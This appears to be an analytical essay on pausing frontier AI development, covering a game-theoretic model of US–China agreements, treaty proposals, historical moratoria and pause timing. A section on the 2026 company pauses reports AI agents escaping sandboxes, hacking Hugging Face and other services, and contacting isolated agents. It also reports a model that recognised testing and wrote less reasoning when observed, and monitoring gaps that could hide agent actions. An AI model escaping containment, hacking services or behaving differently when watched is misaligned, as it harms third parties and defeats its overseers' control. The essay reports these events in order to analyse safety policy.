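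Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, agrees that the United States is ahead. But he said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks this makes cooperation harder.

The United States has a larger advantage in compute. Anthropic calls the democracies' lead in compute substantial and warns against making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. *Why America Wins* put US compute at about five times China's.

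Given that ratio, Gan's 12-month catch-up time seems too long. By his square-root rule, a rival with a fifth of the leader's compute would do its own research at about 45 percent of the leader's speed, but he assumes only 13 percent in his main scenario. When he raises the figure to 42 percent and keeps the lead at six months, the catch-up time falls to 7.6 months.

The comparison is rough because neither country uses all its compute for one project. *Why America Wins* estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced compute and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1 percent. The forecast added that China could catch up or take the lead if it concentrated its compute better than the United States did. A long US pause might give the Chinese government a reason to try.

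On the other hand, a US pause would slow China too if Chinese companies depend heavily on copying US ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow", with China working to catch up in chip production and probably doing best in applying AI. Researchers could study how much Chinese companies copy by comparing how quickly they reproduce advances that US companies publish with how quickly they reproduce those kept secret.

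### When would both sides keep to an agreement?

A joint pause keeps either side from falling behind. In Gan's scenario, if both sides pause for a year and continue safety research, the risk falls to 27 percent, barely lower than the 29 percent after a pause by the leader alone. But a joint pause can last longer, and the risk falls to 7 percent after two years and 2.3 percent after three. If the danger doesn't end when the first side finishes, though, even a two-year joint pause leaves a risk of 79 percent.

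Each country would do best by advancing in secret while the other waited. Gan represents this with a simple game in which each country's outcome is worth 2.5 if both wait and 1.0 if both race. If one country cheats and the other doesn't respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the country that keeps waiting gets 0.6. These values are invented, and Gan says there is no evidence for how much weight to give survival or strategic control.

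The agreement has to make cheating unattractive. If inspectors discover a secret project in time, the other side resumes development and the cheater ends up in an ordinary race, which is worth only 1.0. With these values, cheating is no better than complying once the chance of discovery in time reaches 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. For a cheating follower, "in time" means before it catches up with the paused leader.

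Both countries also have to expect to gain from the agreement. Waiting together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will join if monitoring lowers its payoff by more than that.

Both conditions can hold at the start of a pause and fail later. Because compute keeps accumulating, a secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the two sides hasn't changed. Inspectors then have less time to discover it, so the countries have to pay for more intensive monitoring.

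| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Cooperating becomes worth less than the 1.0 from racing at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and it is still worth less at month 24.

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last longer, until month 31.8, and by then too little of the planned three-year pause would remain for cheating to succeed. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause.

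The two sides could also promise to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5. But if the leader needs two months to restart development after it discovers cheating, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

Deterrence in this game is weak protection, even while the agreement holds. A country that cheats despite a 32 percent chance of discovery succeeds 68 percent of the time. If both countries spent as much on monitoring as they were willing to, cheating at the start of the pause would still succeed about half the time. The agreement therefore depends on both governments weighing the odds as the game assumes. In Gan's model, a follower that overtakes the paused leader would still not finish the takeoff period first. Cheating is worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is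 valuable in itself, for example because the cheater can use it against the other side before the pause ends.

The dates change a lot with the inputs. In the game, a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. Gan also tries the risks from his main scenario, which are 80 percent for racing and 2.3 percent for waiting together. With those numbers, a country that discovers cheating at the start of the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart therefore isn't credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter a cheater. Safety research eventually makes racing less dangerous, but the agreement still holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In the milder scenario, where a full-speed takeoff by one developer carries a 25 percent risk, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately. A stronger follower, with 42 percent of the leader's research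 speed, could keep to the original agreement only until month 2.5.

The time to respond would shrink during any pause that lets usable chips accumulate, but 18.9 months isn't a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

### Plan A and other treaties

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a detailed proposal for such an agreement, called Plan A, which the group recommends but does not predict. According to Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Both sides declare their compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training is allowed only in audited clusters. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets each country take its time without worrying that the other is cutting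 corners.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists four principles behind Plan A. The first is to buy time by banning rapid progress through automated AI research. The second is to publish what happens in frontier training centres, including model designs and training methods. The third is to let companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability. The fourth is to keep progress reversible. If the deal breaks down, the chips the countries added after signing it are destroyed, possibly with kill switches the rival controls.

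A five-year pause is far longer than any period in Gan's examples. If compute doubled every six months throughout, it would grow about a thousandfold, and Gan's equations would give a catch-up time of about five weeks by the end. Both countries would keep to the deal that long only if monitoring cost about a sixth of what he assumes.

But compute might grow much more slowly, especially if the deal discouraged investment. If it grew only as fast as chips get cheaper, doubling every two and a half years, the same equations show that the catch-up time after five years would be about 10 months. Under Gan's other assumptions, the agreement would then last for the whole pause. Whether Plan A could survive therefore depends heavily on how many new chips the two countries build. Kill switches would help by disabling a cheater's newer chips, but only after someone discovered the cheating.

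These calculations assume that Plan A's pause would begin at the start of the takeoff period, with a clear leader. It would begin near the end of that period, when AI makes research about ten times as productive in Gan's model, so a secret project might advance faster. Plan A would also deliberately narrow the gap between the two countries, and Gan finds that agreements between equals are harder to keep. If a country needed to get 12 months ahead to gain a decisive advantage, an agreement between equals would last until month 12.4. If six months were enough, the agreement would never work.

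Publishing research could lower the risk from the less careful side by making monitoring easier and spreading safety knowledge. But it would also help a follower copy the leader, which would leave the leader less time to respond if the deal collapsed.

Scher and colleagues propose a stricter agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as safety requires, potentially decades. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms.

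An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took some of its principles from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues also think verification is practical, because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Small research teams would be harder to find than large data centres, so Scher and colleagues would supplement inspections with interviews and whistleblower reports.

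They also accept several drawbacks. Their agreement would mean losing the US lead and some benefits of better AI, and inspections could reveal sensitive information. Gan notes that, according to earlier research, arms control agreements are rare because the openness that proves compliance can also weaken a country's security. His game includes the cost of monitoring but not this security risk.

An agreement between the United States and China would also have to cover all other countries eventually. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the two stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They propose offering access to AI infrastructure to persuade other countries to join, and sanctioning those that refuse.

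The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that treaties of this kind don't work. There were five recognised nuclear powers when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since. The article credits American promises to defend allies, more than the treaty, with stopping further spread. The treaty didn't stop every country, but we can't tell from this count how many would have acquired the weapons without it. The article's explanation suggests that an AI treaty might work if powerful countries had strong reasons to enforce it.

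### Where the two governments stand

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow down. Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. China's foreign ministry dismissed the US companies' calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's September essay had made that reaction more likely by warning that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world.

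The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials on 20 September, in talks that left out US controls on chip exports. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed on the system at their summit later that week. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also agreed to hold what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November. China's account, in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, describes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

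On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would continue at a Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Another Trump–Xi meeting was expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

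None of these steps limits development or lets inspectors into a data centre. Even the alert system still needs a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to report to each other. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the current relationship allows.

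The dialogue could still prepare for a later agreement. IFP, a US think tank, recommends using it to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. The verification work would help even if neither government wanted a pause yet, because monitoring is the part of Gan's game that negotiators could improve in advance.

### Pausing before there is a deal

Susan Rice, who was national security adviser under Barack Obama, wants the United States and China to negotiate a freeze. They would stop training and releasing new models until both could ensure that AI would not escape human control. Under Lifland's plan, the United States would pause before negotiating, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. If China seemed determined to race no matter what, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing and try to slow China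 down.

Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He accepts that pacing AI worldwide would require Chinese cooperation. But he wants any agreement either to have "ironclad verifiability" or to be so limited that cheating would not threaten a country's military survival, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

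Gan's scenario partly supports Lifland, since a pause by the leader alone can greatly lower risk if it comes early and the leader uses it for safety research. But while the leader waits alone, the follower narrows the real gap, and the catch-up time shrinks by a full month every month. After about five months, less than 6.9 months of catch-up time would remain, too little for the example agreement at Gan's assumed monitoring cost. If both waited for six months, the catch-up time would shrink by less than two months.

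On those numbers, the United States would have about five months to reach a deal, and negotiating a treaty with inspections could easily take longer. At half the monitoring cost, it would have about eight and a half months. The United States might still be able to reach an agreement after losing its lead if a cheater needed a very large lead to gain a decisive advantage. But if the talks failed, it would have less room to slow down later, when its systems were more dangerous.

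### Smaller companies

A pause that binds every company may prevent those that are behind from ever catching up. David Bellamy, a scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR that whoever has the strongest model during a freeze would dominate the market. He estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few companies that already have the most compute, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former US competition regulator, fears that smaller companies would have to sell to a leading one or go out of business.

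The people making this argument would often lose business in a freeze, but that doesn't make it wrong. How much a freeze protects the leaders depends on what it prohibits. If a rule stops companies only above a certain level of capability, those below can keep catching up. The limit that Scher and colleagues propose would protect the leaders much more, because companies could keep using existing models but a newcomer could not legally train one on the scale of DeepSeek-R1.

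It is less clear whether this would also raise the risk of catastrophe. Inspectors could monitor a few large companies more easily than many small ones, and companies that didn't fear losing their position might spend more time on safety. But concentrating AI in a few companies would concentrate power, and the companies left behind would have strong reasons to evade the rules or campaign to repeal them. Plan A tries to avoid this by letting more companies reach the leaders' level, but that brings back the problem of agreements between near equals.

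Companies could avoid a one-sided pause by slowing down together, but competition law could make that harder. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a US federal court, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The consumers argue that such a deal would delay improvements to their AI subscriptions. If the courts agreed with them, a careful company might have to pause alone or wait for the government to make its competitors pause too.

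## Do pauses end when they should, and can they be used again?

A pause can fail even if every company and country obeys it. It might come too early, achieve little and leave people unwilling to pause again when the danger is greater. It might end before it has served its purpose, or it might never end.

Bostrom's list of ways a pause could do harm includes pausing too early and pausing permanently. He also warns that attitudes to AI could become so polarised that institutions can no longer pass careful safety policy, and that AI companies could band together to play down the risks and push safety researchers aside. Enforcing the pause, he adds, could require a control apparatus strong enough to move society towards totalitarianism.

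One supporter of a pause replied online that most of this list describes only unsuccessful pauses, and that a successful one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms and last until there was a consensus on safety. That may be true by definition, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to attempt a pause, because the government can't guarantee that the attempt will succeed.

### Pausing too early

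Bostrom worries that if a pause comes too early, people will decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would be useful. The same supporter concedes that this might have happened after a pause in 2023 but thinks it unlikely in 2026, because AI is now far more capable.

How much this matters depends on how much the early pause achieves. Suppose a full-speed takeoff has a cumulative hazard of 1.386, as in Gan's scenario, and a later pause would remove 0.8 of it but has only an even chance of happening. The 0.8 and the even chance are invented numbers. If a pause now removes 0.1, it lowers total risk as long as the chance of the later pause stays above about 37 percent. If it removes only 0.02, that chance has to stay above 47 percent. So a pause that achieves almost nothing raises total risk if it makes people even slightly less willing to pause again.

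A first pause could also make governments more willing to pause again. It would leave inspectors, legal definitions and a precedent in place, and the next pause should be easier to justify because AI systems would be more dangerous by then. International agreements also take years to negotiate, so governments that wait for the ideal moment to pause may miss it.

People who debate online whether an AI pause could be repeated often cite COVID-19. Governments learned how to develop and distribute vaccines quickly, but lockdowns also created an organised opposition that would resist them next time. An AI pause would disrupt ordinary life much less than a lockdown, so it might provoke less public backlash, but AI companies and their investors would still have strong reasons to campaign against a second one. One participant put the odds that an early pause makes a later one more likely at about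 even, and I know of no measurement that would improve on that guess.

A pause by one country or company uses up its lead over rivals. A pause that binds everybody isn't limited in the same way, so people who say we can pause only once may be thinking of a unilateral pause.

### Ending too soon

In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff period lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. If the developer restarted after six months at its old pace, his equations would give about 57 percent. The shorter pause would still reduce the risk, but by only about half as much.

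A pause that ends early is worse than no pause only if something else also goes wrong. Companies might restart in a rush with the chips they had stockpiled, as Belrose expects, or governments might take the end of the pause as a sign that AI is now safe.

### Never ending

Other critics expect the opposite. In 2023, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 percent. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market.

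Governments could reach that point by passing an open-ended ban, extending a temporary one, or writing rules so strict that nobody can satisfy them. Barnett's example of overly strict rules is nuclear power in the United States, where building reactors has stayed legal but capacity has barely grown since 1990.

He thinks a temporary pause would be extended by default, mainly because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. If people fear that an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, passing a test doesn't prove that it is safe. He doubts that companies could provide such proof in six months, or perhaps even in decades. Compute overhang would make the problem worse, since the longer the pause lasted, the more people would fear a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended. People who wanted the ban for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, would also try to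 keep it.

A long ban would get harder to enforce every year. Barnett used an estimate of the human brain's computing power to argue that about 10²⁴ operations should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. That many operations cost around $1 million in 2023, and Scher and colleagues would ban training that uses more. If a ban raised the price of computer hardware by 1,000 percent, falling prices could cancel the increase within about ten years. Better algorithms would lower the cost further, and small groups can discover them. Barnett concluded that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state, which might do damage to political culture that outlasts the ban.

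This part of his argument weakens the claim that a pause would last forever, because without such a state the ban would eventually break down. That may be the worst outcome for the risk of catastrophe, because cheap hardware would be everywhere and the first groups to use it would be those most willing to break the law.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, gives an economic reason why AI might not recover. On this account, progress depends on better chips, which arrive slowly and steadily, and on growing investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would frighten investors, and restarting the flow of money would be difficult, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter".

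Even then, progress would slow but not stop. If compute grew only as fast as chips get cheaper, growth that would take five years at the current rate would take 25. A pause that ended investment would also leave little compute overhang, so the two warnings can't both be fully right.

Investment has returned after earlier technology crashes. The investor Ruchir Sharma, quoted in The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026), expects a bursting AI bubble to do severe but not permanent damage, and the technology to keep advancing as speculation fades. But he is describing a market crash, and after a legal ban investors would also have to worry about another ban.

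In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026), who founded AI Impacts, finds the fear of a permanent stop hard to understand. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people won't forget about it. She compares the worry to being on fire and refusing to be put out in case you can never get warm again. She thinks people who accept large risks now to avoid a permanent stop trust today's society far more than any later one.

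Grace makes a strong case that a pause wouldn't last forever, but a weaker case that it wouldn't last for decades. People in 2050 could want AI and still be blocked by a regulator who would be blamed for any disaster but get no credit for cures that arrive on time. Barnett's concern about an indefinite pause would hold even if the pause lasted only ten years too long, so he and Grace could both be right.

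A pause of several decades doesn't necessarily raise total catastrophic risk. If other threats add 0.1 percent a year, a 30-year pause leaves the total unchanged if it lowers AI risk from 10 percent to about 7.3 percent, or from 50 percent to about 48.5 percent. The greater harm comes from delaying AI's benefits. Bostrom, who judges AI policy by the interests of people alive today, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that advanced AI might cure. Someone who gives those deaths a lot of weight has reason to fear a long pause even if it makes AI safer.

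### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

History offers a few cases against which to check these predictions. The one with the clearest rebound is the nuclear test moratorium.

By the late 1950s, radioactive fallout alarmed people in many countries, especially after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 contaminated inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring stations and inspections could detect most tests. President Eisenhower then offered to stop American tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would begin, if the Soviet Union stopped too. Britain joined them.

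The moratorium covered all nuclear explosions, but no treaty required it and no inspectors checked compliance. All three countries hurried to test before it began. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the last seven weeks. Together, the three countries carried out 116 tests in 1958, more than twice as many as in 1957.

After two final Soviet tests in early November, the pause held for almost three years. Weapons laboratories kept working on new designs, and negotiators still disagreed about inspections. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

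The Soviet Union ended the moratorium during the Berlin crisis. It announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded its first device two days later. By early November it had carried out almost 60 tests, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest explosion humans have ever produced. Preparations for so many tests must have started well before the announcement. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but needed until April 1962 to resume large-scale testing in the atmosphere. Countries carried out 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year.

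| Period | Nuclear tests by all countries |
|---|---|
| 1955–1958 | 228 |
| 1959–1962, including the pause | 252 |

There were at least as many tests in the four years that included the pause as in the four years before. But testing had been growing quickly before 1958, so the later total might have been much higher without the moratorium. The Berlin crisis could also have led to more tests with or without a pause. The figures are consistent with the pause mostly postponing tests, but we can't tell from them how many it prevented.

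The experience made American leaders less willing to repeat the same kind of pause. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. But in August 1963 the United States still signed a treaty with the Soviet Union and Britain that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect the others' explosions from outside their borders. Underground tests, which were much harder to monitor, continued for decades.

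Barnett lists the 1958 moratorium among pauses that later became permanent bans, but the ban came after the pause had collapsed and covered only part of what the pause had.

### Genetic engineering and dangerous viruses

Biologists ended the recombinant DNA moratorium in a much more orderly way. Researchers had learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that bacteria carrying genes from cancer-causing viruses might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, as well as experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

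Other experiments with recombinant DNA continued. Biologists met at Asilomar in California the following February, about seven months after the letter, and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. They continued to prohibit the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into formal guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

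The first pause didn't prevent a second. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to halt the riskier experiments for three months. The halt lasted about seven months, until the city adopted its own safety rules.

Research on dangerous viruses has gone through three pauses. In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to stop work on making bird flu spread more easily between mammals, after two teams had made it do so in ferrets. They announced a 60-day halt, but it lasted a year.

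The US government ordered the second pause in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. It stopped new federal funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Scientists could still study these viruses in other ways, and the order didn't apply to laboratories with other sources of funding. Officials later exempted about half of the affected projects.

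During the pause, the government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, and an advisory board used it to recommend a new review process. The pause ended in December 2017, after 38 months, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them. Critics complained that the reviews were secret and covered too few experiments. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous work of this kind until a stricter policy was ready.

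Neither the voluntary halt of 2012 nor the three-year funding pause prevented the next pause. New accidents and continuing distrust seem to have mattered more than disappointment with the earlier pause. This series of pauses gives less support to the hope that a pause will settle the question it was meant to settle.

### Germany's nuclear moratorium, 2011

Barnett's main example of a temporary measure that became permanent is German nuclear power. Three days after the Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended a recent extension of German reactors' lifetimes. The next day she announced that the seven oldest reactors would shut down for three months while experts reviewed their safety. An eighth was already offline, and the other nine kept running.

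The Reactor Safety Commission found no technical reason to close the plants immediately. A separate ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. Parliament voted in June by a large majority to keep the eight reactors shut and close the others by the end of 2022. The last three received a short extension during the gas shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and closed in April 2023. Coal plants replaced some of the lost electricity for years, so the policy also increased deaths from air pollution.

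The moratorium became permanent, but a 2002 law already required Germany to phase out nuclear power by about the early 2020s. Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lifetimes only in late 2010, against strong public opposition, and the moratorium let her reverse that decision. For AI, this suggests that a temporary pause is most likely to become permanent where a majority already wants a permanent stop. It also shows that a safety review doesn't necessarily decide when a pause ends.

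### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies have paused only parts of their work, and only briefly. OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's models had broken out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, while smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued. OpenAI later stressed that the pause "did not halt all research", and promised to slow or stop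 again if it couldn't make a system safe enough.

Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had also stopped some work that summer, halting outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. On 20 September, about a month after the announcement, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and reached an outside chatbot. California's attorney general later alleged, in a claim no court has tested, that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked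 Hugging Face*.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models a second time, and that pause has ended. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

Before restarting, OpenAI cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI repaired the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors, though one may still exist.

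Outsiders can't yet confirm that the repairs worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

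IBTimes UK's account of the California lawsuit describes no escapes after the one on 20 September, which happened before the restart. This is weak evidence that the second pause succeeded, because incidents can take a long time to become public. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control but had publicly reported only 27 by mid-November.

The pauses don't seem to have delayed OpenAI much. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. The second pause came soon after the first, so the company was still willing to stop again. But stopping for 11 days disrupts a company much less than stopping for a year, and OpenAI faced lawsuits over escaped agents, which gave it strong reasons to repair its systems anyway.

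These pauses had a narrow purpose. Stronger sandboxes make it harder for an AI to escape, but they don't show whether it would try. Outside testers found that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If the summer pause had been meant to establish that Astra was safe, it would have ended too soon.

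Competition makes it hard for companies to wait, according to 80,000 Hours, because a company that does can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards weren't adequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes a pause least likely in a close race, when companies have the strongest reasons to cut corners. Anthropic's pause that summer shows it can still choose to stop some work without a binding promise.

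A company could make a pause easier to accept by deciding beforehand when to end it. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends pauses in which training resumes if other companies don't follow. Such a condition limits how long a unilateral pause can last, but rivals who know about it might wait for the pause to end.

### How much these cases can show

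The table compares how long each pause was supposed to last with how long it did last.

| Pause | Announced length or condition | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | One year | 34 months |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until scientists could assess or control the hazards | About 7 months |
| Bird flu experiments, 2012 | 60 days | 12 months |
| US virus research funding, 2014 | Until a new policy was ready | 38 months |
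| German reactors, 2011 | Three months | Permanent for eight reactors |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Announced after it had begun | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Until safeguards were strong enough | 11 days |

All three fixed-length pauses on this list ran longer than planned, as did the local one in Cambridge. That fits Barnett's expectation that governments and researchers extend pauses more readily than they cut them short. But only the German one became permanent.

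Five historical pauses are far too few to estimate how often pauses become permanent. Even in a random sample, one permanent pause in five would be consistent with a true rate from below 1 percent to about 72 percent. And these five aren't a random sample, because people remember the pauses that led to famous conferences, treaties or disasters.

The cases are especially poor evidence about whether early pauses use up political will. If a disappointing pause makes people reject the next one, the rejected pause won't be among the cases because it never happened. Historians could search records of failed proposals and count how often opponents cited an earlier pause as a reason to say no.

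These pauses also took place under different conditions than an AI pause would. The recombinant DNA moratorium involved a small community of biologists with little money at stake. Nuclear tests could be detected from a distance, while a training run can look like ordinary computing. The banned activity did not become several times cheaper every year in any of these cases.

The OpenAI pauses are the closest in subject, but the company could test its repairs in days by running agents against them. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a superintelligent AI would stay under human control. A pause meant to last until someone develops one could go on for decades, or end when people lose patience.

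## When should a pause begin, and how long should it last?

Another month of pause lowers total risk if the month's safety research removes more later danger than the waiting adds. Let m be the knowledge gained in a month, measured so that it lowers all later hazard by roughly the fraction m. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w the hazard of standing still for a month. The month saves about m × A and costs w, so it is worth taking if

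m × A > w.

Step hazard doesn't count towards w, because a paused developer isn't advancing. Gan proves the rule for pauses of any length, assuming that development then resumes on the same path and at the same pace as before. He credits the underlying condition to Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) and to Bostrom.

### What a month is worth

At the start of the takeoff period in Gan's scenario, a month of research at the usual rate adds 0.086 of knowledge, the hazard ahead is 1.386, and standing still costs about 0.002. The net saving is

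0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117.

That lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. The table applies the rule to later starting dates, using Gan's equations.

| Month when the pause starts | Later hazard removed per month | Hazard added per month | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
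| 15.9 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The amount of risk that a one-month pause removes falls slowly over the first year of the takeoff and then drops sharply. By month 15.9 of the 18-month takeoff, the current system is so dangerous, and so little of the takeoff is left to make safer, that another month of pause does more harm than good. This cutoff depends slightly on how the developer uses its compute during the pause. It moves to month 16.7 if the developer's research chips go to safety work, and to month 14.8 if all chips serve customers.

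For a 12-month pause at the start, the savings add up to 0.875, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan chose the value of m to produce that drop, so the rule shows only how the benefit changes with the starting date.

In Binder's simpler model, advanced AI arrives at a single moment and causes a catastrophe with probability p, which safety research lowers each year. Until then, other threats carry a hazard rate of b a year. The chance of surviving both after a delay of t years is e^(−bt) × (1 − p). This is highest when the chance of surviving AI, 1 − p, is growing at the rate b.

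Suppose the AI risk is 50 percent today and falls by a tenth of its value each year. If other threats add 0.1 percent a year, the best delay is about 38 years, by which time the AI risk is just under 1 percent. If they add 1 percent a year, the best delay is about 17 years. The best delay can be this long because Binder's model includes no rival and no ongoing risk from AI itself during the delay.

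### What brings a pause to an end

Gan proves that if only catastrophe risk matters, the best length for this kind of pause is either zero or the longest that a deadline allows. Safety research lowers the hazard ahead and the hazard during the pause in the same proportion, so if the first month reduces risk, every later month does too, though by less. Gan sets the deadline at 12 months, the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up.

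Without a rival, a pause might instead end because researchers run out of useful things to learn from the same system. Suppose the monthly gain in knowledge starts at Gan's value and halves each year. A pause at the start of the takeoff then remains worthwhile until research has slowed to about a fiftieth of its original rate, which takes 5.7 years.

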